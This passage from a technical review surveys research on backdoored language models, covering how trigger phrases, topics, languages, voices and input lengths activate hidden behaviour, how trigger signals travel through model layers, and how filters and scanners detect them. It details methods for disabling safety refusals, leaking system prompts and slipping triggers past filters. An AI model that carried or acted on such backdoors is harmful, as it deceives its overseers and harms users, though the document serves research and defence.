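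Alternative words reportedly activate the backdoor too, but every alternative tested was a fragment of the original phrase. On Llama, "BadMag" activated it 66% of the time and "gic" 32%. On Qwen, "gic" worked on only 6% of requests. These results again show that models learn phrases loosely, but they provide little evidence about whether unrelated words would work.

### Carrying the signal

Once the 8B Gaperon model has assembled the French trigger phrase, the signal stays in the last token's hidden state through the middle layers. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced that state with its corrupt version, the switch to French largely disappeared at every layer they tested. This was partly inevitable, because the phrase came at the end of the prompt and a model always predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state. Their test of the other eight trigger tokens is more informative.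 Corrupting those tokens had almost no effect from layer 28 onward, so by then the switch no longer depended on them.

They then tested whether the signal looks like French. For each layer they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the score w · h + b to label a hidden state h as French or English. The probes identified natural French text correctly at every layer. After the trigger phrase, however, the probability they assigned to French was near zero through most of the middle and late layers, particularly layers 17 to 26, and returned to nearly 1 only at the last layer.

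A signal can matter to the model and still be invisible to a probe. Suppose the phrase adds a vector s to the hidden state. The probe's score becomes

w · (h + s) + b = w · h + w · s + b

Kulumba and colleagues describe the trigger's signal as travelling in a subspace orthogonal to the model's representation of natural language identity. If the signal s is orthogonal to the vector w used to score language identity, then w · s is zero and adding s to the hidden state doesn't change the score. A later layer can still respond to the signal if it compares the hidden state with a different vector, r, for which r · s is not zero.

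Their own check weakens the geometric part of this claim. They calculated a direction from English to French by subtracting the hidden states of 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The resulting differences aligned well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29 they varied so much that there was no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The probes are better evidence, but they may be flawed too, because they were trained on sentences written entirely in one language, whereas a triggered prompt is English up to the Latin phrase. A probe might correctly detect that the text so far is English while the model is preparing to continue in French.

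A third study of Gaperon supports a separate signal without relying on a French direction. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ aⱼ dⱼ

Here dⱼ is a direction, called a feature, and aⱼ is its strength, which is zero for most features in any one state. Antoun and colleagues looked for features that responded to the trigger phrase but not to ordinary text or to requests to translate into the target language. They then removed features from triggered prompts, or added them to prompts without the phrase, and checked which language the model wrote in.

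At layer 15 of the 8B model, features in the outputs of individual attention and MLP layers could identify the phrase almost perfectly, but changing them hardly affected which language the model wrote in. Features in the hidden state had much more influence. In the strongest run for French, removing the selected features cut the rate of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature to English prompts without the phrase produced French 89% of the time. A single direction halfway through the network can therefore take the place of the phrase. This was the best of many runs, so it doesn't show the typical effect.

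Stopping the model from producing German was easier than making it do so. Removing features cut the rate of German from 92% to zero in one run, but adding a single feature that responded to the German phrase almost never produced German. However, an autoencoder trained on text without any triggers found a feature that produced German for 93% of prompts. The model therefore has a direction that leads to German, but the features that best identify the phrase are not enough to produce it.

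### Changing the output

At the end of the network, the signal has to raise the probability of French words. Kulumba and colleagues found that the MLP in the last layer accounted for most of this increase, with a recovery of about 62%. Attention in layer 17 came second at 22%, but its contribution varied widely between prompts.

Lasnier and colleagues asked whether the phrase uses the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. They made two lists of heads. For the trigger list, they took each head's average output after the real phrase and inserted it into a run with a fake phrase. They then measured how much this raised the log probability of the first token, y, of a French or German continuation:

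Δ = log p(y | fake phrase, patched head) − log p(y | fake phrase)

The researchers made the list of language heads without using trigger phrases. They compared a passage in the target language with the same passage in English and measured which attention heads made a continuation in the target language more likely.

Lasnier and colleagues then compared the top ten heads on each list with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes, which means the lists shared between three and six heads. In the 8B model, they shared five for French and six for German. Two random lists of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average.

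The most strongly shared head also had a similar average output after the French phrase and after natural French text, and the same was true for German. Cosine similarities ranged from 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where the similarity was 0.13. Outputs for different languages were much less alike. The models also used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger phrases in Gaperon, so these heads are not just a by-product of the backdoors.

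Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the phrases hijack existing language components. The overlap between trigger heads and language heads is far above chance, but half of the ten French trigger heads in the 8B model are not on the language list. Disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the phrase, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. They attribute the French result to the large amount of French in the training data, which probably gave the models several ways to produce it. The shared heads may contribute to the switch to French, but the larger models don't depend on them.

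### Separate at first, shared at the end

The first two Gaperon studies mostly describe different layers, so they disagree less than they seem to. One finds that the phrase uses the model's language components, and the other finds that its signal avoids the representation of language. In the 8B model, whose layers run from 0 to 31, the three heads that stand out in both French lists are in layers 27 and 30. The probes fail mainly in layers 17 to 26. Kulumba and colleagues also found that the last layer processes the signal in the same way as natural French, which agrees with Lasnier and colleagues' findings.

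The two studies' results still differ for layers 8 to 30. Kulumba and colleagues found that individual components there contributed little to the switch, apart from attention in layer 17. Lasnier and colleagues ranked heads against one another, so a head could reach the top ten with a small effect. They also used average outputs and a different measure of success. Both studies point to layer 17, where one head was important for both the French and German phrases. But Kulumba and colleagues could not reliably cause or prevent the switch by intervening there, so the layer's role is still unclear.

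Overall, the evidence favours a mixture of the two designs, in which the model learns a specific mechanism for recognising the phrase and producing a signal that activates an ability it already had.

This may not hold for every target output. Gaperon could write French before it learnt to respond to Latin, but a model has no existing tendency to reply with one arbitrary sentence. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence remained almost fully effective when the model learnt to ignore phrases with other kinds of target, whereas the backdoor for French did not. The paper suggests that fixed sentences rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. They may also work more like lookup entries and share less machinery with other backdoors.

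### A phrase that turns off refusal

A chat model can also already answer harmful requests, though safety training normally suppresses this ability. Li and colleagues compared hidden states for harmless instructions, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a trigger phrase. At layer 1 of Llama-2-7B, the states for harmful requests were much the same with and without the phrase. By layers 11 and 21, the states for requests with the phrase had moved towards those for harmless instructions, and at layer 31 they were closer to those than to the states for harmful requests without the phrase.

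Li and colleagues take this to mean that the phrase makes the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless. That would fit the Gaperon results, in which the model first recognises the phrase and later switches to an existing behaviour. But the similarity could also result from the decision to answer. A model that is about to give helpful instructions may have similar hidden states whether or not the request is harmful.

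An automated search for other strings that would make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones found garbled text with no apparent connection to the trigger phrases. On 712 harmful requests, the average success rates of these strings were within 3 percentage points of those of the original phrases on each of five models.

This seems to show that a backdoor planted with one phrase can also be triggered by many other strings, but the evidence is less direct. The search kept only strings that reached 90% of the original phrase's success rate on a smaller set of requests, so some of the similarity comes from selection. The search also borrows from GCG, a method for finding strings that make ordinary chat models answer harmful requests. Some of the strings may therefore bypass the safety training without using the backdoor. Li and colleagues compare them with the original phrases, but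 separating the two effects would require a comparison with strings found in unpoisoned models.

Their pruning defence offers some evidence that the garbled strings and the original phrases share a mechanism. They used the garbled strings to choose about 0.1% of neurons to weaken, which cut the original phrases' average success rate from 65.18% to 2.52%. However, the same drop could occur if those neurons help the model answer harmful requests in general.

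### What another phrase has to add

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, come closer to a multi-phrase backdoor. They trained models with two different triggers for the same target output, again an answer to a harmful request. For each trigger t, they calculated the average change it made to the last token's hidden state at each layer:

Δh(t) = mean of [h(x ⊕ t) − h(x)]

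Iwahana and colleagues compared the changes that the word "BadMagic" and a long random string caused inside the model. The two changes had a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 1.0 in the middle and later layers. Similarity in the lower layers varied much more with the kind of trigger. Even the changes for a fixed phrase and a writing style, such as that of the Bible or Shakespeare, had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8 in the later layers. They caution that some of this similarity may arise because the model is about to write similar answers.

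Phrases with different targets can also share some of the mechanism. In Gaperon, the French and German phrases shared three of their top ten heads in the 1B model, five in the 8B model and six in the 24B model. Antoun and colleagues found the same trend for features. The two phrases shared none in the 1B model, but in the 8B model they shared some in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared. Their comparison text did not include fake Latin phrases, so some shared features might respond to unusual Latin in general. Lasnier and colleagues controlled for this and still found more sharing in larger models.

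These findings suggest a simple way to divide the cost of K phrases with one target output:

cost = S + R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K

Rᵢ is the training the model needs to recognise phrase i and connect it to the common signal. S is the training it needs to turn that signal into the target output, and it needs this training only once. S should be small for an output the model can already produce, such as French, and may be much larger for a new one, such as a specific command.

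Suppose an agent needs 1,000 poisoned examples to learn a command with its first trigger phrase, 900 for the command and 100 for the phrase. Ten phrases would then need 1,900 examples, compared with 10,000 if the agent had to relearn the command for each phrase. This split is invented, and no experiment described so far has measured it. Sivapiromrat and colleagues used the same number of examples for every phrase, so their results don't show whether the agent could have learned the second and third phrases from fewer.

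Yan and colleagues' attack changes only the embedding of each new word, which shows that it is possible to add trigger recognition alone. An attacker who can only poison data has to rely on training to produce the same effect.

Two unrelated phrases have different tokens, so the model has to learn to recognize each one separately, even if both produce the same signal afterwards. Similar phrases can share part of this recognition step as well, which would explain why they reinforced each other in the experiments of Sivapiromrat and colleagues. The earlier calculation for a fixed budget assumed that unrelated phrases share nothing. If they do share the training needed to learn the target output, that calculation underestimates what an attacker could achieve with several unrelated phrases, especially when the output is hard to learn.

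## Attacks that shift the model's internal state

If several phrases can produce the same internal signal, an attacker might try to control that signal directly instead of adding phrases. A fixed-phrase backdoor activates only on inputs that contain a certain string, and it often produces only one label, sentence or command. An attacker can loosen these two limits separately, and whether controlling the signal helps depends on which one is the obstacle.

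A small extension of the earlier formula keeps the two apart. With reach R and attack success rate s, the backdoor activates on a share R · s of inputs. Let u be the share of those activations in which the changed output is of any use to the attacker. The attack then achieves its purpose on a share

R · s · u

of inputs. Suppose that a phrase appears in 2% of inputs and succeeds 90% of the time, and that the target output is one false statement about tax. If only one in twenty of the affected users asked about tax, the attack misleads people on 0.09% of inputs. A backdoor that made the answer wrong whatever the question would raise u to 1 and the share to 1.8%. No effect, however broad, can lift the share above the reach of 2%. For that, the attacker needs more phrases or a different kind of condition.

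Several backdoors described earlier have a broad effect. The Latin phrase in Gaperon changes the language of any English text, and the phrases that turn off refusal work on many requests. Steering is another way to produce a broad effect.

### Steering

Steering changes a general property of a model's output by adding the same vector to its hidden states:

h ← h + αz

Here h is the hidden state at some layer, z is the steering vector, and α sets the strength. The arrow means the model continues with the new state in place of the old one.

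Suppose that someone wants a model to answer in French. They can run it on many French texts and many English ones, average the hidden states of each group at one layer, and take the difference:

z = (μ_French − μ_English) / ‖μ_French − μ_English‖

Dividing the difference by its length gives z a length of one, so α alone determines the size of the shift. When the model reads an English question, adding αz moves the hidden state towards those of French texts, and the later layers process this shifted state.

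Steering has a broad effect because it changes the scores of many tokens at once. This is easiest to see in the last layer, where the model scores each possible next token as w · h, the dot product of that token's vector w and the hidden state h. Steering changes this score by α w · z. It raises the scores of tokens whose vectors point the same way as z, which here would include many French words, and lowers the scores of tokens whose vectors point the other way. The shift changes the language of the answer, but the prompt still determines what the answer is about. Steering in an earlier layer has a less predictable effect on the scores because the shift passes through the rest of the network.

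Antoun and colleagues did something similar when they made the 8B Gaperon model produce French by adding a single feature. A plain difference of averages may not always work as well, since Kulumba and colleagues found no stable French direction in that model's later layers.

The formula contains no trigger, so it affects every input it is applied to. The Trojan Activation Attack adds malicious vectors of this kind at run time, so it needs access to the running model, as Ahlers, Passon and colleagues explain in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Most of the attackers considered so far lose their access once somebody else deploys the model. To use steering, they have to put the shift into something the victim will run.

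### A fixed string with a broad effect

*Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents STEEREDIT, a method that edits a chat model's weights so that a trigger shifts the model's internal state towards compliance with harmful requests. The attacker needs a small set of example prompts and write access to the weights before deployment, but no access afterwards.

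Earlier edits tied the trigger to an agreeing first word such as "Sure". A model can open with that word and then refuse, or give harmless advice on a related subject, because its safety training still affects every later word. Yin and colleagues call this fallback and wanted to fix it. They measure it as the share of answers that begin with a phrase from a fixed list of agreeing openings, minus the attack success rate. An attack succeeds only if a grading model finds specific harmful content in the answer.

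The table gives results for Llama-2-7b-chat on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. JailbreakEdit forces the model to begin its answer with a word of agreement. DualEdit, a later edit, also tries to stop the model from refusing after it has agreed.

| Method | Success with trigger | Success without trigger | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 0.0% | 0.3% | 10.8% |
| JailbreakEdit | 38.5% | 1.0% | 42.6% |
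| DualEdit | 60.1% | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 41.0% | 0.4% | 19.2% |
| STEEREDIT | 60.0% | 1.0% | 13.6% |

The success and fallback rates add up to the share of answers that began by agreeing. For JailbreakEdit this share was 81.1%, but fewer than half of those answers went on to provide the harmful content. For STEEREDIT it was 73.6%, and about four in five of those answers provided the harmful content. The shift therefore did not make the model agree more often than the forced first word did, but it made the model more likely to keep agreeing for the whole answer.

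DualEdit's success rate was effectively the same, since the gap of 0.1 points is smaller than one of the benchmark's 288 requests. DualEdit's higher fallback also matters little to an attacker by itself, since a refusal and an unhelpful answer are both failures. The other benchmarks provide stronger evidence for STEEREDIT. On Do-Not-Answer, STEEREDIT succeeded on 80.1% of requests with the trigger and 5.0% without, compared with 50.4% and 19.8% for DualEdit.

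Fine-tuning was competitive with STEEREDIT, with a higher success rate in three of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, including Qwen2.5-7B on StrongREJECT (51.6% against 45.7%). But it did more damage to the model's ordinary abilities. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 74.6% to 48.8% after fine-tuning, compared with 74.0% after STEEREDIT. An attacker who can fine-tune a model can therefore get a similarly broad effect without steering, but the owner is more likely to notice a drop in quality.

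None of this broadens the set of inputs that trigger the backdoor. These tests used the trigger "cf", the rare letter pair that Kurita and colleagues used in 2020. Yin and colleagues also tried other strings on Llama-3-8B.

| Trigger | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 2.3% | 53.5% | 51.2 |
| "ek" | 2.8% | 53.0% | 50.2 |
| "here" | 61.3% | 65.9% | 4.6 |
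| Unusual three-word phrase | 1.0% | 28.8% | 27.8 |

When the intended trigger was the common word "here", the model also answered 61.3% of harmful requests that did not contain it, so adding the word raised the rate by less than five percentage points. The long phrase did not have this problem, but it worked only about half as often as "cf". Dai and Chen had found that longer triggers worked at least as well as shorter ones when the attacker trained the model on poisoned examples. Yin and colleagues tested only one long phrase and one common word, so the size of either effect is uncertain. The method seems weakest with common words, which an attacker needs when relying on other people to write the trigger. The shared vector of Yan and colleagues can work with many trigger words, but each is still a fixed word.

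Another test on the same model shows that the attack's effect is separate from the condition that activates it. When Yin and colleagues removed the constraint that confines the shift to triggered inputs, the attack's success rate without the trigger rose from 2.3% to 63.7%. The shift still had its broad effect, but the trigger was no longer useful.

### A shift carried by an add-on

Ahlers and colleagues left the language model untouched and put the backdoor in a sparse autoencoder. Researchers sometimes insert one into a running model to study or steer it, so that its approximation, b + Σ aⱼ dⱼ, replaces the hidden state. The altered version computes the same strengths aⱼ for a given hidden state but has different directions dⱼ and a different constant b, so it changes the approximation by

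Δh = Δb + Σ aⱼ Δdⱼ

The first term is the same for every input, like an ordinary steering vector. The second term depends on which features are active, so the shift can differ between prompts, which allows a component that only adds vectors to respond to a trigger.

The target output was a harmless line of code that prints "Hello World", which the model was meant to insert into programs without being asked. Without any trigger, the median success rate across layers was 92.4% for Gemma 3 4B, 87.8% for Qwen3 1.7B and 88.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Ahlers and colleagues then trained versions to insert the line when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. In the first ten layers of Gemma, the model inserted it in 95.0% to 98.6% of the 2024 prompts and at most 2.2% of the 2023 prompts. Moving the autoencoder from layer 10 to layer 12 raised the share of tasks for which it got both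 versions right from 7.9% to 90.6%.

An attack can therefore shift the internal state and still have a narrow effect, in this case inserting one line of code. In most settings it also reaches few people, because it affects only those who run the model with the altered autoencoder. Conventionally fine-tuned backdoors inserted the line in 93.9% to 100% of tests, but they were trained on 131 programming tasks instead of 25 and tested on different tasks, so the figures don't show which method is better.

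### Topics

The trigger can also be a property of the input that no single string captures. In Virtual Prompt Injection, it is a topic, such as a particular politician. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The attacker collects questions about the politician, adds an instruction to describe that politician negatively, and has another language model write the answers. The attacker then removes the instruction and trains the victim's model on the original questions paired with the slanted answers.

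The trained model behaves as if the instruction were still there whenever the topic comes up. If g is a model without a backdoor, p is the missing instruction and T is the topic, the attacker wants

f(x) ≈ g(x ⊕ p) if x is about T, and f(x) ≈ g(x) otherwise

Both the condition and the effect are broad. A user can ask about the politician's record, speeches or schooling in any words, and gets a different negative answer each time. The names that earlier attacks used as triggers, such as "James Bond", are almost as broad, but a name would not be triggered by a question that mentions only "the finance minister". The hundred angry sentences of Dutta and colleagues, which partly worked as a trigger for anger in general, fall between the two in breadth.

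Das and colleagues ran more than 1,000 evaluations of topic triggers and fixed-token triggers, including the composite attack of Huang and colleagues. They assume the attacker builds the model, for example to influence public opinion, and so can poison any share of the training data. Both kinds of trigger could produce the intended bias while largely preserving general performance. Topic triggers were generally better at producing negative bias, and both kinds were weak at producing positive bias. The toy classifier suggests a possible reason. If chat models already tend to speak well of most subjects, favourable examples leave little error to learn from, and the finished model has little room to become more favourable.

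The tests of fixed tokens added them to prompts that were also about the chosen topic. The comparison therefore shows which trigger produces a stronger bias when it is present, but not how often users would trigger each one. Users writing their own prompts would mention the topic far more often than they would type the tokens. Das and colleagues judge attacks by their effectiveness, the model's general performance, resistance to removal and the damage that removal does. These criteria don't cover how often the bias spreads to a neighbouring topic, such as another politician in the same party.

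### Languages

*BadLingual* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the language of the input as the trigger. The attacker is a model provider who wants to harm speakers of one language. In the simpler version, the attacker knows which task the model will perform, translates a small share of that task's training examples into the chosen language, and changes their outputs. The researchers tested both a derogatory sentence about the language's speakers and a fixed wrong answer as the target output.

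When the models classified news or film reviews, the attack success rate was between 96.2% and 99.9% in each of seven languages, and accuracy on English text fell by at most about one point. When the models wrote answers to questions, the success rate passed 90% in 40 of 48 tests on two datasets of everyday reasoning. On a set of school science questions, it ranged from 25.5% to 96.7%.

The false activation rate on English questions was at most 1.8% in 71 of 72 tests. The exception was 40.54%, for a DeepSeek model with German as the trigger. The paper's formula counts any answer in a different language from the question as a false activation, so it would include a harmless answer in German but miss an insult in English. The tests also used English as the only untriggered language, so they provide little evidence about near misses such as Dutch for a German trigger or Spanish for an Italian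 one.

The attack depended on more than the language of the input. Wang and colleagues trained a Llama model on one set of everyday reasoning questions, where the attack succeeded on 96.6% of French inputs. On French questions from other datasets, it succeeded on 74.1% of school science questions, 63.0% of mathematics questions, 8.4% of yes/no questions and 5.8% of questions about physical objects. The model seems to have learnt to respond to French combined with a particular kind of question.

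Their second version, BadLingual, tries to remove the extra condition. It searches for wording changes that stop the backdoor from activating, then trains the model to give the target output anyway. They tested it with three chat models, three trigger languages and six tasks. The largest improvement was for French on Llama, where average success rose from 40.5% to 77.9%. Across all nine combinations of model and language, average success rose from 37.6% to 49.6%, although two combinations got worse. Results for individual combinations ranged from 16.0% to 88.6%. Wang and colleagues left false activation out of this part of the study, so it is unclear whether wider activation in the trigger language also caused more activation in other languages.

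A list of phrases could in principle do much the same job. Suppose that ten common French words each appear in 30% of French messages, independently of one another. At least one of them would then appear in

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

of messages. A multi-phrase backdoor with these words would have almost the same reach as a language trigger. It would also activate on English messages that quote a little French, which a model that judges the whole text might avoid. No experiment here establishes which of the two the poisoned models had learnt.

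### Voices

In *You Are the Trigger*, the backdoor is triggered by a particular person's voice. The attack applies to models that transcribe speech or respond to it directly. The attacker controls the fine-tuning and has public recordings of the target speaker. The attacker first trains the model to tell speakers apart, then trains it to produce a chosen output when the target speaks while still transcribing other people correctly. The target speaker activates the backdoor just by talking, and the trigger does not appear in a transcript of the conversation.

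The main experiment used recordings of an actor and replaced each transcript with a fixed sentence. The table shows success on new recordings of the actor and false activation on recordings of other people. The third column uses clips from the same collection as the actor's, and the last uses FLEURS, a separate speech dataset.

| Model | Success | False activation, same collection | False activation, FLEURS |
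|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.5% |

The first two models only transcribe speech, while the Qwen models are language models that accept audio. Anyone testing the Qwen models on FLEURS would soon notice the backdoor, since it replaced at least one transcript in six. Results also depended on the voice. For four other actors, the attack on Whisper-medium succeeded on 49.9% to 67.7% of clips.

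Voices similar to the target's can also trigger the backdoor. For one actor, Whisper-medium gave the target output on 10.9% of clips from the 16 most similar voices, and ten of those speakers triggered it at least once. For the main target, the larger version of Whisper raised success to 99.5% but also raised false activation on the most similar voices from 2.8% to 7.2%. Some people triggered the backdoor by accident much more often than others, and all 22 false activations among speakers with the same accent came from two people.

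Even a low false activation rate can make an attack imprecise if the target person is rare among the speakers. Let π be the share of clips that come from the target and φ the false activation rate on the rest. The share of activations that hit the intended person is

π s / (π s + (1 − π) φ)

With the Whisper-medium figures of 90.2% and 1.7%, this is about 98% on a device that the target uses half the time, and about 5% on a service where the target accounts for one clip in a thousand. The 1.7% rate comes from only 80 clips per run, so the 5% estimate in particular is rough.

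Recording conditions also affect the attack's success rate. Background noise reduced it to 81.4%, and limiting the sound to the frequency range of a telephone line reduced it to 53.2%. The 53.2% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 49 points, so the backdoor must have worked almost every time in one run and almost never in another.

The researchers also tested effects that depend on what the target says. In one test, the model had to add or remove a "not" in the target's sentences and leave the rest unchanged. It succeeded on 35.0% of suitable clips, far below the rate for a fixed sentence. When the researchers skipped the first stage of training, it succeeded on only 12.6%.

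In another test, the speech model inserted a money-transfer instruction into the transcript, which then went to an agent with access to a simulated bank. Whisper-medium inserted the instruction for 93.2% of the target's clips. The four agents carried it out in 47.9% to 82.3% of the cases tested, so the full attack would succeed for roughly 45% to 77% of the target's clips.

The backdoor in Whisper relies on information that the model already had. Even when the model was trained without the first stage, a simple classifier could recognise the target's voice from the last encoder layer with about 98% accuracy. The first stage made this information far more prominent. To test whether this mattered, the researchers used activation patching on 16 clips where the model trained with both stages gave the target output and the model trained without the first stage did not. Copying the output of one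 late layer from the two-stage model into the other model produced the target output on 12 clips. The voice thus activates the backdoor through an internal shift, much as the Latin phrase does in Gaperon, but the trigger does not depend on particular words.

### Input length

*MetaBackdoor* uses the number of tokens in the input as the trigger, regardless of the input's content or source. Attention by itself does not account for word order, so language models add information about each token's position. Without it, a model could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The same information lets a model detect how long an input is.

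If L(x) is the length of input x, the attacker can choose between three conditions:

- L(x) ≥ τ, which holds for every input from a certain length upwards
- τ₁ ≤ L(x) ≤ τ₂, which holds for a range of lengths
- L(x) = τ, which holds for one exact length

The poisoned examples pair inputs of suitable length with the target output. In the researchers' experiments, 90 examples were enough for a reliable backdoor. They used naturally long texts so that the model could not learn to react to filler instead. They then altered length and position information separately in a trained model. The backdoor responded to the relative positions of the tokens available to attention, not to the physical length of the sequence, empty padding, or moving all positions by the same amount.

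This trigger can activate without anyone intending it, because conversations get longer as they continue. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, published after the paper, describes a test in which the model produced a fake call to an email tool, with the conversation so far as the message. It did so in 75% of trials once the conversation had passed 700 tokens. If each question and answer together add 150 tokens, a user would pass 700 in the fifth exchange. The researchers regard this as a proof of concept, since its reliability depends on the model and on how the application handles tool calls.

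A second target output was the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. The model learnt to reveal system prompts it had not seen in training, including random strings of letters and digits. The effect is broad in that the model copies whatever instructions it has, though the action is always the same.

A length trigger is imprecise. It affects nearly everyone who talks to the model for long enough, including anyone who pastes in a long document, and it can't target a particular person, company or subject. Requiring a range of lengths narrows it somewhat. Requiring an exact length narrows it most, but the attacker then has to know exactly how the application formats its prompts. The researchers also tested a composite trigger that required both a certain length and a phrase. If the phrase appears in 2% of inputs and 10% of inputs are long enough, about 0.2%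 of inputs meet both conditions, assuming the two are independent.

### How the designs compare

The table compares these attacks to attacks triggered by fixed phrases. For conditions other than phrases, reach is the share of relevant inputs that meet the condition. Precision is how well the attack stays confined to the inputs the attacker wants. Durability is how well it survives later changes to the model or its inputs.

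| Design | Reach | Precision | Access needed | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed phrase | Inputs that contain the phrase | High for a rare phrase, if training covers near misses | Training data or weights | Varies from almost no loss to almost complete loss after further training |
| Several fixed phrases | Grows with each phrase that covers new inputs | Falls if the phrases are common or loosely learnt | Training data or weights | Older phrases can fade if the attacker adds new ones later |
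| Fixed string with a steering effect | Same as one phrase | Good for "cf", very poor for "here" | Weights | No test of further training |
| Altered autoencoder | Only where somebody runs the model with it | Nearly perfect at some layers, poor at others | The published add-on | Lasts only while the add-on is in use |
| Topic | Any request about the topic | Unknown for neighbouring topics | Training data, or the whole training process | Defences weaken it but harm the model or need much computing |
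| Language | Most inputs in the language on the trained task, fewer on others | High against English in most tests, unknown for related languages | The whole training process | Translating inputs into English would remove the trigger |
| Voice | Most clear recordings of one person | Differs widely between models, lower for similar voices | Fine-tuning, plus recordings of the person | Nearly disappeared from Whisper after clean fine-tuning, partly survived in Qwen |
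| Length | Every input in the chosen range | Low for a threshold, higher for an exact length | Training data | About 40% success after retraining on an unrelated task |

The durability figures for voice and length triggers come from different kinds of retraining, so they don't show that length triggers last longer. In *You Are the Trigger*, clean fine-tuning left the attack with a success rate of at most 2.3% on Whisper-medium. On the 3B Qwen model, fine-tuning on unrelated speech reduced the success rate from 41.8% to 19.2% for one speaker, but only from 50.9% to 45.7% for another. The figure of about 40% for a length trigger, from Help Net Security, concerns text models and a different task.

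Das and colleagues come closest to comparing trigger conditions directly, in their work on topics and tokens, but their tokens appeared only in prompts about the topic. Yin and colleagues compare methods of producing one broad effect, all with a fixed string as the trigger. No study covered here compares ten phrases with a topic or a language on both reach and false activation while keeping the model, target output and amount of poison the same. Such a test would show whether an attacker who needs more reach should add phrases or replace them with a broader condition.

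## Finding and removing phrase backdoors

The number of phrases matters to defenders too, and it affects detection and repair differently. To reject a suspect model, a defender only has to find one phrase. To keep using the model, they have to disable every phrase. Suppose that a search finds each phrase with probability d, independently of the others. For a model with K phrases,

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − d)^K

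chance of finding all = d^K

If d, the chance of finding each phrase, is 80%, then a model with three phrases gives a 99% chance of finding at least one but only a 51% chance of finding all three. With ten phrases, the chance of finding all of them falls to 11%. Extra phrases should therefore make a backdoored model easier to detect and harder to clean. This assumes that each phrase stays equally easy to find, which may not hold if the attacker has to divide a fixed number of poisoned examples among them.

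### Filtering the text

The simplest defences look for the phrase in the text itself. ONION, a filter from 2021, removes each word of an input in turn and measures how much the perplexity falls:

fᵢ = perplexity of the text − perplexity of the text without word i

If fᵢ is above a threshold, the filter deletes the word before the text reaches the model. This works against triggers like "cf", because a review becomes much more predictable without a stray pair of letters.

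Deleting words that make a text less predictable works poorly against triggers that are ordinary phrases. "James Bond" is not surprising in a film review, and deleting only "James" could make the text less predictable. The method also works poorly against whole-sentence triggers, because deleting one word leaves the rest of the sentence and may make it ungrammatical. A lower threshold would catch more triggers, but it would also delete unusual names and technical terms that the model needs.

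The filter checks each input separately, so adding more trigger phrases to the model doesn't change the filter's chance of catching any one of them. An attacker who types the trigger can still benefit from having several to try. If the filter blocks each phrase with probability b, independently of the others, at least one of K phrases gets through with probability 1 − b^K. With ten phrases and b = 0.9, that is 65%. An attacker who can test the filter beforehand gets the same benefit by choosing one phrase that passes.

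Developers can also filter the training data. Sivapiromrat and colleagues note that such filters work against poisoned examples with wrong labels but not against clean-label attacks. Repetition may also be a clue, because a phrase that appears 150 times, always with the same label, stands out in a small dataset. Spreading a fixed amount of poison across more phrases weakens this clue. When Dutta and colleagues experimented with a hundred angry sentences, each appeared only about four times.

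### Making the model leak its phrase

A defender who receives a finished model usually has no access to its training data, but the model may have memorised some of it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that uses this memorised data to find a backdoor without knowing the trigger phrase or the target output.

Chat models read conversations in a fixed format, with markers that show where the user's turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally precedes a user's message, and the model writes the message itself, often one that closely resembles a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings. For models trained to output a fixed hostile sentence, the share of leaked texts that contained the trigger phrase averaged between 54% and 95%, depending on the model. For models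 trained to write insecure code, the averages were 42% and 51%.

The scanner next groups similar texts, takes the largest group and keeps the strings that recur in it. It cuts these into short candidates, places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · likelihood of the normal answer

A low score suggests that the candidate is a trigger. The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. In backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger phrase attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. This may be compatible with earlier findings that some heads attend strongly to triggers, since the scanner averages over all heads in the layers it examines. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and it falls sharply when a phrase forces the model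 to produce one sentence. The last term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each of the three terms counts.

Finally, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests them on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If a candidate makes the answers to these unrelated questions much more alike, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable programs.

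The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced the fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models, a false-positive rate of up to about 20% is consistent with that result. In three of the five missed fixed-sentence backdoors, part of the target output scored better than the trigger phrase. In the other two, the scanner had not kept the phrase.

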